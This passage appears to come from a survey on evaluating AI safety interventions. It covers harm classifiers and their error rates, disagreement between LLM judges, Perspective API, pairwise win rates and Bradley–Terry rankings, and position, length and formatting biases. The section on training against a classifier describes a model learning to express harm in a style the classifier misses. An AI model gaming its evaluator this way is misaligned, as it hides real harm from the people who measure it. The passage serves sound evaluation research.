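Luo and colleagues count an answer as harmful only if a classifier flags it and it passes an automatic coherence check. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) instead excludes incoherent answers from the calculation and reports the share of answers judged coherent. The choice of method can reverse a result. Suppose a baseline model gives 100 coherent answers, 15 of them harmful. After steering, 60 of its 100 answers are gibberish and 8 of the other 40 are harmful. The harm rate has fallen from 15% to 8% of all answers, but risen from 15% to 20% of coherent ones. Both rates are correct, but only the drop in coherent answers from 100% to 40% makes it obvious that steering has badly damaged the model.

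Coherence checks also misclassify some answers. The one in *Compositional Unalignment* fails any answer shorter than 15 characters, which would exclude a refusal such as "No, I won't." It also fails answers in which more than 12% of the letters are from outside the Latin alphabet, so it would reject a good answer in Chinese. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* recommends always reporting perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, alongside the safety score. High perplexity does not prove that an answer is nonsense, but researchers can use it to choose which answers to check.

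### Harms that evaluators define differently

In the cases above, people could have settled which answers were harmful. For some other kinds of harm, it is much less clear that they could, and the share of answers flagged then depends on whose definition of harm the classifier or judge applies.

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges rate the same answers from GPT-4o-mini. Most of the answers concerned automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and the rest concerned violence, crime and similar subjects. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. When the judges rated whether English answers were safe, alpha was 0.60 for violence and related subjects but −0.04 for automated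 decisions and advice.

The judges agreed on 74% of the verdicts about decisions and advice, but this raw figure hides much of this problem. Most judges called nearly everything safe, so they would often agree even without making the same distinctions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the main exception. It marked most of these answers as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers, gave every one of them the same verdict in all six languages tested. An intervention that taught a model to stop estimating people's credit scores might therefore greatly reduce Haiku's flagged rate and have no effect on GPT-4o-mini's. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which judge is closer to the truth, and contested advice may not have a single right answer.

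Disagreement among trained classifiers also varies by subject. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared safety judges with reference labels on 35,508 answers in Chinese and found the most conflict in a catch-all "other" category, followed by sexual and vulgar content. One of the classifiers, Qwen3Guard, can also label an answer as disputed. To calculate the share of answers flagged as unsafe, a researcher must decide whether to count disputed answers as safe or unsafe, and this choice can change the result even if the model doesn't change.

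Two safety classifiers can disagree widely about the same answers. In *Topological Steering* (Guérand and Nguyen, 2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 51% of an unmodified Llama model's answers to 104 harmful prompts, while HarmBench's classifier flagged 1%. Steering the model increased the share flagged by 18.3 percentage points on Llama Guard and 1.9 on HarmBench.

A difference in definitions probably does not explain all of this. Guérand and Nguyen searched for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and found them in all but three of the 104 original answers, so at least 50 of the 53 answers that Llama Guard flagged contained one. Harmful content can follow such a phrase, but a problem with the set-up seems more likely. They warn that the scores depend on details such as the classifier's prompt and server configuration.

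A researcher can write a definition of safety into an LLM judge's prompt, but the judge may not apply it. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, three of them specially trained for safety. Explaining recent slang and events to the judges raised their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06 on a set of 194 prompts. New definitions of safety had much less influence, and when these differed from what the judges had learned in training, the judges mostly kept to what they had learned.

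Another option is to avoid the difficult cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a smaller test set of the 41 behaviours, out of 100, that its judges classified most accurately, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain is an automatic result of selecting behaviours by accuracy. The smaller set also covers a narrower range of behaviours, so an intervention that worked only on obvious harms would score too high on it.

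### When the classifier also guides training

The problems above arise by accident, but training a model to satisfy a classifier and then grading it with the same classifier creates them systematically.

If a model produces 100 harmful answers in 1,000, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 80 harmful answers and 45 harmless ones, for a flagged rate of 12.5%. Suppose engineers then train the model until every answer that the classifier used to flag has become a harmless one that it does not flag. The flagged rate falls to zero, but the 20 harmful answers that the classifier missed remain, so the true rate of harm is 2%.

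The drop from 10% to 2% is real progress and a good reason to use classifiers in training. But the same classifier can no longer measure the remaining 2%, because its sensitivity on the new model's answers is zero. Correcting for its error rates doesn't work either, since that would require dividing by zero.

Suppose a rival method, developed without this classifier, cuts harm to 1% and leaves the classifier's error rates unchanged. Its flagged rate will be about 5.8%, nearly all of it false alarms. Ranking by flagged rate would put the other model first, even though it produces twice as much harm. Worse, training could teach the model to express the same harm in a style that the classifier misses. The flagged rate would then fall to zero while harm stayed at 10%.

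Perspective API is an example of a whole field depending on one classifier. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 as a free tool for moderating online comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. In 61 of them, researchers used it to evaluate language models, and in 29 they used it to filter training data.

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective API both to filter training data and to score the resulting models. If the API wrongly rates harmless text about gay people as toxic, the filter removes that text from the training data, the model learns to write less of it, and the model's toxicity score improves as a result. Human raters exposed the problem in that study, which running Perspective API again could not have done.

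The definition of toxicity that spread through this research came from one company, Jigsaw, which did not apply it consistently. In public, Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues report that the instructions for the people who labelled the training data accepted either condition alone. They also cite a case in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. An intervention that made a model answer more often in Hindi could have lowered its toxicity score for that reason alone.

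Jigsaw retrained its classifier without versioning it, which also distorted comparisons between interventions. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored stored text from several detoxification studies. For one recent method, UDDIA, the average score of the worst continuation per prompt fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, although the text was unchanged. Scores shifted by different amounts for different methods, so subtracting a fixed amount from the old scores would not have made them comparable with the new ones. Relative to its competitors, UDDIA looked more toxic than it had a few months earlier, and an older method, DAPT, looked less toxic.

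Jigsaw will close Perspective API at the end of 2026, citing lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and will not help users move to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers will be able to compare future classifiers with it. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, is not an independent check because its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. Its scores therefore reflect much of the same concept of toxicity.

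### The case for classifiers

Other scoring tools share most of these faults. LLM judges also disagree about contested harms, and a company can quietly update a judge it hosts online, as Jigsaw did with Perspective API. In practice, the case for using a classifier depends on whether researchers have a better tool for scoring a very large number of answers.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* evaluated four models on five fine-tuning datasets, with four settings and five stages of training for each. Asking each of the resulting 400 versions 1,840 safety questions produces 736,000 answers. The human labelling in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a large effort for this field, covered less than 1% of that number. A classifier with a few billion parameters can label all of them on a researcher's own hardware, cheaply enough to repeat the labelling whenever the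 model changes.

Classifiers with downloadable weights also avoid silent updates. Researchers can keep one version of Llama Guard for years and, with random sampling turned off, expect it to give the same text the same label. Any change in the score must then come from a change in the answers, though the labels can still be wrong. Downloadable weights also let other researchers find the classifier's mistakes, as Eiras and colleagues did. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open classifiers with clear version numbers for this reason, together with human labels wherever possible.

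A small number of human labels can show whether a particular result is sound. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) edited the weights of a Qwen model to make it less harmful, and had two people label its answers before and after. In English, the number of unsafe answers fell from 84 to 7 by the classifier's count and from 88 to 3 by the human count. The human labels matched the classifier's on 96% of answers both before and after the edit. The classifier scores correctly showed that the edit had worked, though they slightly understated the improvement. They were less reliable for measuring the remaining harm, since at least four of the seven answers flagged after the edit were false alarms. The researchers chose this model for the check because it produced the least garbled text of all the models they had edited, so the 96% agreement may not hold for models whose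 text is more garbled after editing.

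## What a pairwise win rate estimates

A pairwise win rate estimates the chance that a judge will prefer the changed model's answer to the reference model's on prompts like those in the test set. A classifier score that has been checked against human labels can instead estimate the share of a model's answers that are harmful. The win rate can go up while harm also goes up, even if the judge never makes a mistake.

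### Counting wins and ties

Counting a tie as half a win is a convention that affects the result. The model in the earlier example, with 200 wins, 220 ties and 100 losses, has a win rate of 59.6% under this rule. Dropping the ties would give 66.7%, and counting only outright wins would give 38.5%.

Counting ties as half also pulls the win rate towards 50%. If a judge ties 90% of comparisons, no model can score above 55% or below 45%. The judge in *SHARD* tied more than 90% of its harmlessness comparisons, so a win rate of 52% on such a test could reflect a large difference.

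A win rate also depends on the mix of prompts. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had an average win rate of 63.8% on mathematics questions and 32.6% on reasoning questions, so including more of either would have changed its overall win rate.

### From many comparisons to one scale

A researcher with five interventions to compare will have a table of win rates and will probably want a single ranking. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, applied to whole models instead of the individual answers that reward models score. It gives each language model $i$ a strength $s_i$, and the gap between two strengths follows from how often one model beats the other:

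$$s_i - s_j = \ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{1-P(i \text{ beats } j)}$$

For example:

- If a steered model beats its baseline 73% of the time, it is $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$ point stronger.
- If a fine-tuned model beats the steered one 73% of the time, it is 2 points stronger than the baseline and should beat it about 88% of the time.

Real results never fit the model perfectly, so researchers choose the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. The basic model doesn't allow for ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the common fix, which is to count a tie as half a win, and two extensions that model ties directly. In both extensions, ties become more likely as the two strengths get closer.

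The strengths contain mostly the same information as the win rates. If every model has been compared only with the reference model, each model's strength depends on a single win rate, and a higher win rate always means a higher strength. Ranking the models by strength therefore gives the same order as ranking them by win rate.

Comparing every pair of models does not change this much. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when all pairs are equally likely to be compared and data is unlimited, a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by their average probability of beating the others. Voting theorists call this average the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the result back to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry.

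### Wins without sizes

A pairwise verdict is ordinal, so it ranks two answers without measuring how much better one is than the other. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the problem with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units to the user. Model B has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is far more useful.

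Whitfill and Slocum prove more generally that no procedure that uses only which answer won can always pick the model its developer would most prefer, because a record of wins and losses doesn't show how much each one matters.

A large gap between two Bradley–Terry strengths means only that the judge picks one side very consistently, not that this side is much better. Whitfill and Slocum compare removing an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice. Judges would choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the estimated gaps would be equally large.

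To measure how much better one answer was than another, researchers asked people how much they would pay to replace one with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. In one pair, the preferred answer explained some common data structures and the other was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error; the recorded value was 6.34. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" accurately and the preferred one was more formal; the value was 0.13. Each pair adds one win to a win rate, even though the first value is about fifty times the second. People only stated these amounts and did not have to pay them, so the exact ratio is not very reliable.

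Averaging over people causes the same problem as averaging over prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Answers that leave it out therefore win most comparisons, even though the few students who need the grant lose far more from the omission than the others gain.

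### The choice of reference model

A win rate also depends on the opponent. A model that beats a dangerous baseline 62% of the time may still be dangerous, and a 62% win rate against one reference model is not comparable with 62% against another. In a test of harmlessness alone, a model could never do better than tie with a perfectly harmless opponent.

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of opponent affects a ranking. They used 22 models and 750 prompts from the Arena-Hard-v2.0 benchmark, two thirds of them hard technical or logical problems and the rest creative writing. Five LLM judges compared every pair of models on every prompt, about 866,000 comparisons in total. The researchers then ranked the models using only the comparisons with a single reference model, and repeated this with each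 of the 22 models as the reference.

They compared each ranking with the one from all pairs and with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. Their measure was Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. These are some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Reference model | Agreement with all-pairs ranking | Agreement with human ranking | Informative comparisons |
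|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (mid-ranked) | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (weak) | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 (strongest) | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

The strongest and weakest models were the worst references. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so with o3 as the reference, those prompts don't help rank the other models. The last column gives the share of cases in which two models got different verdicts against the reference, since only those cases help rank them.

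The human ranking is hard to match here, since even the all-pairs ranking had an agreement of only 0.495 with it. Still, the choice of reference affected agreement at least as much as the choice of judge. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, agreement with humans ranged from 0.324 to 0.581 depending on the reference. Across the five judges, with all pairs compared, it ranged only from 0.333 to 0.514.

Researchers testing an intervention usually have an obvious reference, the baseline model, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a natural baseline where one exists. They add that the results then support conclusions only about the pairs the judge compared. If a steered model beats the baseline 60% of the time and a fine-tuned one beats it 55% of the time, these win rates don't show that the steered model is better than the fine-tuned one. With three models, comparing every pair takes no more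 judgments than comparing each model with an outside reference, so there is little reason not to do it.

### Preferences that go in circles

Ranking two interventions by their results against a shared baseline relies on transitivity, the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Win rates can violate it even when the judge is perfectly consistent on every prompt. Suppose a test has equal numbers of medical, legal and coding prompts, and the judge ranks three models as follows:

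| Prompts | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Fine-tuned | Steered | Baseline |
| Legal | Steered | Baseline | Fine-tuned |
| Coding | Baseline | Fine-tuned | Steered |

The fine-tuned model beats the steered one on two thirds of the prompts, the steered model beats the baseline on two thirds, and the baseline beats the fine-tuned model on two thirds. A Bradley–Terry fit would give all three models the same strength and predict a 50% win rate for each pair.

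An LLM judge's preferences can also be inconsistent on a single prompt. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested sets of three models and found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of prompts, compared with 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge. Later research summarized in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) similarly found that non-transitivity is common, varies with the model and task, and is worse in weaker judges.

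A low average rate of cycles can hide inconsistent judgments on particular prompts. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four LLM judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents for coherence. Depending on the judge, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples of summaries formed a cycle, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. This is partly because eight summaries make 56 triples, so each document has many chances to contain a cycle. If cycles occurred independently at a rate of 0.8%, about 36% of documents would have at least one, close to the 33% observed for the most consistent judge. For the least consistent judge, Mistral Small, cycles were concentrated in certain documents, and 30% of the triples in its worst document were circular.

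Most of these contradictions average out over a whole test set. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the overall win rates of 20 models after averaging the verdicts from both answer orders, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, so the two should have beaten Claude 3 Opus equally often, but GPT-4o won 68% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo won 72%. Discrepancies of this size were enough to change the ranking, and only 20% of the models kept the same position regardless of which of the 20 was the reference.

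Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that such findings make judges look worse than they are, because most inconsistency involves pairs of nearly equal quality, where a wrong verdict does little damage to a ranking. They had six LLM judges compare 200 school texts for readability, showing each pair in both orders. The weakest judge, Gemma 3 4B, gave the same verdict in both orders only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two judges' rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Across all their tests, consistency on the most unequal pairs strongly predicted ranking accuracy, while consistency on the closest pairs predicted it only weakly.

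This is reassuring for ranking items of very different quality, but less so for evaluating an alignment intervention. A lightly edited model and its baseline often give similar answers, so many comparisons are close. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more when the competitors are similar. Zheng and colleagues found a related pattern in GPT-4's agreement with human voters, which rose from about 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

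### From more wins to a safer model

Papers on alignment interventions sometimes treat a higher win rate as evidence of greater safety. The inference has three premises:

1. When two answers differ in safety, the judge prefers the safer one.
2. The answers differ in safety often enough to affect the total.
3. Counting every prompt equally reflects how much harm the answers do.

The second and third can be false even if the first is true. Suppose a judge compares an edited model with its baseline on 1,000 ordinary prompts. The baseline gives 10 harmful answers. The edited model fixes all 10 but gives harmful answers to 30 other prompts, and the judge detects all of these differences.

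| Prompts | Number | Edited model wins | Edited model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers harmless | 960 | 610 | 350 |
| Only the baseline's answer harmful | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only the edited model's answer harmful | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 | 380 |

The edited model has a win rate of 62%, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 3%. Perhaps the edit made its answers clearer or better organized, which helped on the 960 prompts that did not involve safety.

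The win rate barely reflects safety, even though the judge never overlooks a harmful answer. If the edited model had fixed the 10 harmful answers, introduced no new ones, and won the other 30 prompts at its usual rate, its win rate would have been 63.9%. The win rates for eliminating harmful answers and for tripling them therefore differ by less than two percentage points. The standard error of a win rate on 1,000 prompts is about 1.5 points, so a researcher could easily mistake that difference for noise.

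A formula shows why. Let $f$ be the share of prompts on which exactly one of the two answers is harmful, $g$ the share of those on which the edited model's answer is the safe one, and $w$ its win rate on all other prompts. With a judge that always prefers the safe answer,

$$\text{win rate} = (1-f)\,w + f\,g, \qquad \text{change in harm rate} = f\,(1-2g)$$

In the example, $f$ is 0.04, $g$ is 0.25 and $w$ is 0.635. When $f$ is small, the win rate depends almost entirely on $w$, which is unrelated to harm. The change in harm depends only on $f$ and $g$.

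One remedy is to ask the judge only which answer is more harmful. The edited model then wins 10 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 960. If ties count as half a win, its win rate is 49%, which looks like a draw. If ties are excluded, its win rate is 25%, which shows that harm increased but not that it went from 1% to 3%. A researcher would need the counts of wins, losses and ties to see both the direction of the change and how rarely the answers differed in safety.

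Another remedy is to use prompts likely to draw out harmful answers, which raises $f$. This helps with the second premise but not the third. If an edited model stops being rude on 20 prompts and starts giving usable instructions for making a poison on 10, it wins the comparison on harm by 20 to 10.

### Clinicians' votes and their safety ratings

Testing these premises requires preferences and safety ratings for the same answers, preferably from the same people. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected both from more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians cast 26,804 votes comparing 13 models' answers to medical questions, without knowing which models had written them. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness, where −1 or below meant a clinically meaningful failure. The judges were human experts,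 so the quirks of LLM judges cannot explain any gap between preference and safety.

The table below shows six of the twelve models for which Elhassan and colleagues report results, in order of Bradley–Terry strength.

| Model | Preference strength | Harmlessness failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% |
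| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% |

The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, had the highest failure rate of all twelve. Llama 3.3 70B was second from last in preference, but its failure rate was little more than a third as high. The gap of 1.35 between their strengths implies that clinicians would choose GPT-OSS about 79% of the time. Across the twelve models, preference strength and failure rate have a correlation of about −0.06, so knowing one says almost nothing about the other. (A figure in the paper gives −0.61, which the tabulated results do not reproduce.)

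GPT-OSS and Llama answered different sets of cases, so these figures do not establish that GPT-OSS is more dangerous. Failure rates ranged from 0.3% of harmlessness ratings in endocrinology to 31.2% in pathology, so a model that received more pathology questions would look worse. Elhassan and colleagues give the same warning. Neither GPT-OSS nor Llama received the image-based heart-trace questions that many other models failed, but their text questions may still have differed in difficulty.

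The individual votes are a fairer test, since both answers in a pair respond to the same question. For about 5,200 comparisons, the clinician who voted had also rated both answers. The chosen answer was less harmless than the rejected one in 4.0% of these votes, and less or equally harmless in 46.0%. By subtraction, the two were equally harmless in 42% and the chosen one was more harmless in 54%. When the ratings differed, clinicians chose the answer they had rated more harmless about 93% of the time.

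That is good evidence for the first premise, and it makes the paper's title seem too strong. But the evidence may overstate the case, because a clinician who liked an answer might also have rated it as more harmless. It also includes only the votes with complete data, about a fifth of the total.

The second premise had less support. In 42% of votes, the two answers were equally harmless, so the choice depended on something else. This was often accuracy, which also matters for safety, but in 19.8% of votes the chosen answer had no advantage on any safety criterion. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did.

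A difference in ratings also does not always mean a difference in harm. An answer rated +2 for harmlessness is safer than one rated +1, but neither counts as a failure. A model could win many votes through differences of this kind, giving it a high preference strength, and still have a high failure rate because it fails badly on a minority of cases.

Elhassan and colleagues tried to correct the ranking by reversing every vote in which the rejected answer had scored higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitting the Bradley–Terry model. This changed the ranks of several models. But the new ranking is still based on wins, so a clinician's choice of a dangerous answer over a safe one counts against a model exactly as much as a choice between two good answers.

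## Position, length, style and self-preference in LLM judges

LLM judges make mistakes that human voters make less often or in a different form, because features such as the order or formatting of the answers influence their verdicts. Such a bias distorts a win rate only if it favours one model's answers more than the other's. A simple extension of the Bradley–Terry model shows when this happens. If $P$ is the chance that the judge picks the changed model's answer, then

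$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = (q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{base}}) + b\,(x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{base}})$$

$q$ is the quality that an unbiased judge would see in each answer, $x$ is the amount of some irrelevant feature, such as length, and $b$ is the strength of the judge's bias towards that feature. If both answers have the same $x$, the bias cancels, however strong it is. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) relies on this by using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to write both answers in every pair and then judge them, so a preference for its own writing could not help either side.

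Alignment interventions usually change $x$. A model fine-tuned on cautious examples tends to write longer answers than its baseline, with more warnings and apologies. If $b$ is 0.4 and the answers differ by one unit of $x$, the fine-tuned model will win 60% of comparisons between equally good answers. Adding more prompts narrows the confidence interval around the win rate but doesn't reduce this bias.

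### Position

Position bias is the easiest to deal with because the researcher decides which answer comes first. The researcher can measure it by showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65.0% of pairs, and Claude-v1 did so for 23.8%.

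Newer judges also vary in position bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won on 72% of questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 59% with GPT-4.1-mini, although with only 29 questions the second figure could easily be due to chance. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias when five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared an answer with an exact copy. That test is probably too easy, since a judge can detect that the answers match and declare a tie.

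*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found far more inconsistency in real pairs. Models from four open-weight families of 2024 (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judged one another's answers. They picked a different winner after the swap in 55.4% of pairs. The rate ranged from 42.1% for Qwen to 78.8% for Gemma.

Random mistakes alone would not make a judge's two verdicts differ more than 50% of the time. If a judge has a real preference and independently expresses it with probability $p$ each time, its verdicts differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. If the judge instead ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability $q$, it chooses different models with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Gemma's rate of 78.8% would correspond to $q \approx 0.88$, so it may have been choosing mostly by position.

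Judging both orders also makes it possible to separate preference from position. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show that position bias raises the log-odds for an answer when it comes first and lowers them by the same amount when it comes second. In slightly simplified notation, with $\theta$ for the preference and $\beta$ for the position bias,

$$\ell_{\text{first}} = \theta + \beta, \qquad \ell_{\text{second}} = \theta - \beta$$

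The average of the two is $\theta$, and half their difference is $\beta$. If a judge picks the changed model's answer 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the preference without position bias is about 62%. With only one order, we can't tell $\theta$ and $\beta$ apart.

Zheng and colleagues count a pair as a tie if the verdict changes when the order is swapped. For large tests, they suggest judging each pair once in a random order, which takes half as many judgments. If the judge never declares a tie itself and ties count as half a win, both methods give the same win rate on average. Judging both orders also lets a researcher measure how often the verdict changes.

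Neither method recovers a preference hidden by position bias. If a judge reverses 55.4% of its verdicts when the answers are swapped, and the changed model wins 75% of the other pairs, the model's win rate is only 61%. Counting reversals as ties also makes individual verdicts less accurate when one answer is better. Soumik tested this on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal. GPT-4o chose correctly 73% of the time in a single order and 62% when reversals counted as ties. Counting ties affects the win rate less than individual accuracy, because each reversed pair contains one right and one wrong verdict, which average to the half win a tie receives.

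A better prompt can reduce reversals. Soumik asked Claude Sonnet 4 to score both answers on five criteria and reason step by step before giving a verdict. On MT-Bench questions, ties under the swap rule fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, and agreement with human voters rose from 58.8% to 69.5%.

### Length

Length is harder to handle than position because it is a property of the answer itself. Longer answers are sometimes better, so a test for length bias has to lengthen an answer without improving it. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and inserted a reworded copy of each list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

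Soumik ran a similar test on newer judges, pairing 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The last column shows the share of pairs in which the judge preferred formatted text minus the share in which it preferred plain prose.

| Judge | Length bias | Formatting bias |
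|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

So a fine-tuned model that has only become wordier would win more often with three of these judges and perhaps slightly less often with Claude. The judges did favor longer answers when the extra length was useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, each of the five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

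The best-known correction is from 2024. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, worked with AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo was both the reference model and the judge. They found that a model could raise its score just by writing more. To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{sd}} + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

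The sum inside the logistic function $\sigma$ has three parts:

- $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the general advantage of model $m$ over the reference model $b$.
- The middle term is for length. It takes the difference in length between the answers $z_m$ and $z_b$ and divides it by the standard deviation of such differences. The function $\tanh$ then flattens large values, because going from 900 extra words to 1,000 should matter less than going from none to 100. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length is linked to winning.
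- In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ measures how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. This average is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's. If a model's advantage were zero, $\phi$ were 0.6 and its answer were one standard deviation longer, the regression would predict a 61% chance of winning with the length term and 50% without it.

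To test the correction, they told GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed and compared the results with its own standard answers.

| GPT-4 Turbo's instruction | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |

The correction removed most of the effect of asking for detail and raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. But the score still depended on length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the length-controlled win rate of a fine-tuned Llama 3 model ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested answer length changed.

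### When shorter answers are the improvement

Length control can also remove a real improvement. For example, a baseline model might pad many of its answers with repetition, and an intervention might teach it to stop. Where the baseline answers had no padding, the new answers are about as long and win about half the time. Where the baseline answers were padded, the new ones are shorter and better, so they usually win. Because wins correlate with shorter answers, the regression attributes them to length. Setting the length term to zero then gives a win rate near 50%, as if the intervention had no effect.

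In causal terms, length is a mediator, meaning that an intervention can affect the verdict by changing the length of the response. Dubois and colleagues treat this mediator as undesirable and estimate only the intervention's direct effect, with length held fixed. This is the right quantity if length influences the verdict only through the judge's bias. The regression cannot test this assumption, because a judge's bias and a real benefit of brevity would produce the same link between length and wins. The same problem affects an intervention that adds useful warnings, since the correction may attribute their value to the extra words.

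When a safety intervention replaces long harmful answers with two-sentence refusals, almost none of the new answers to harmful prompts are as long as the old ones, so the length-controlled win rate for those prompts is an extrapolation. Dubois and colleagues showed that extrapolation can be badly wrong. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the reference answers and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to length and gave a corrected win rate of 25.9%. The published method includes a penalty on large values of $\phi$, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

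A large gap between the raw and length-controlled win rates is therefore a reason for people to read some of the answers and judge whether the difference in length is padding or useful content, which the regression does not measure.

### Formatting and apologies

The formatting column in the table of Soumik's results compares the same content written as plain prose and with headings, lists and bold text. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version. That might have been a reasonable judgment about readability, so Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4's bias from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Soumik also suggests giving all answers the same formatting before judging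 them, so that an intervention would not be penalized if it happened to teach a model to write without lists.

These tests asked judges about general quality, whereas *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked them which of two answers was safer. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts on child sexual abuse material, other sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Five language models supplied the answers, which the researchers grouped into 2,303 pairs with human labels, half of them concerning child sexual abuse material. The judges were 11 models from five families, most of them released in 2024, and each could choose either answer or a tie.

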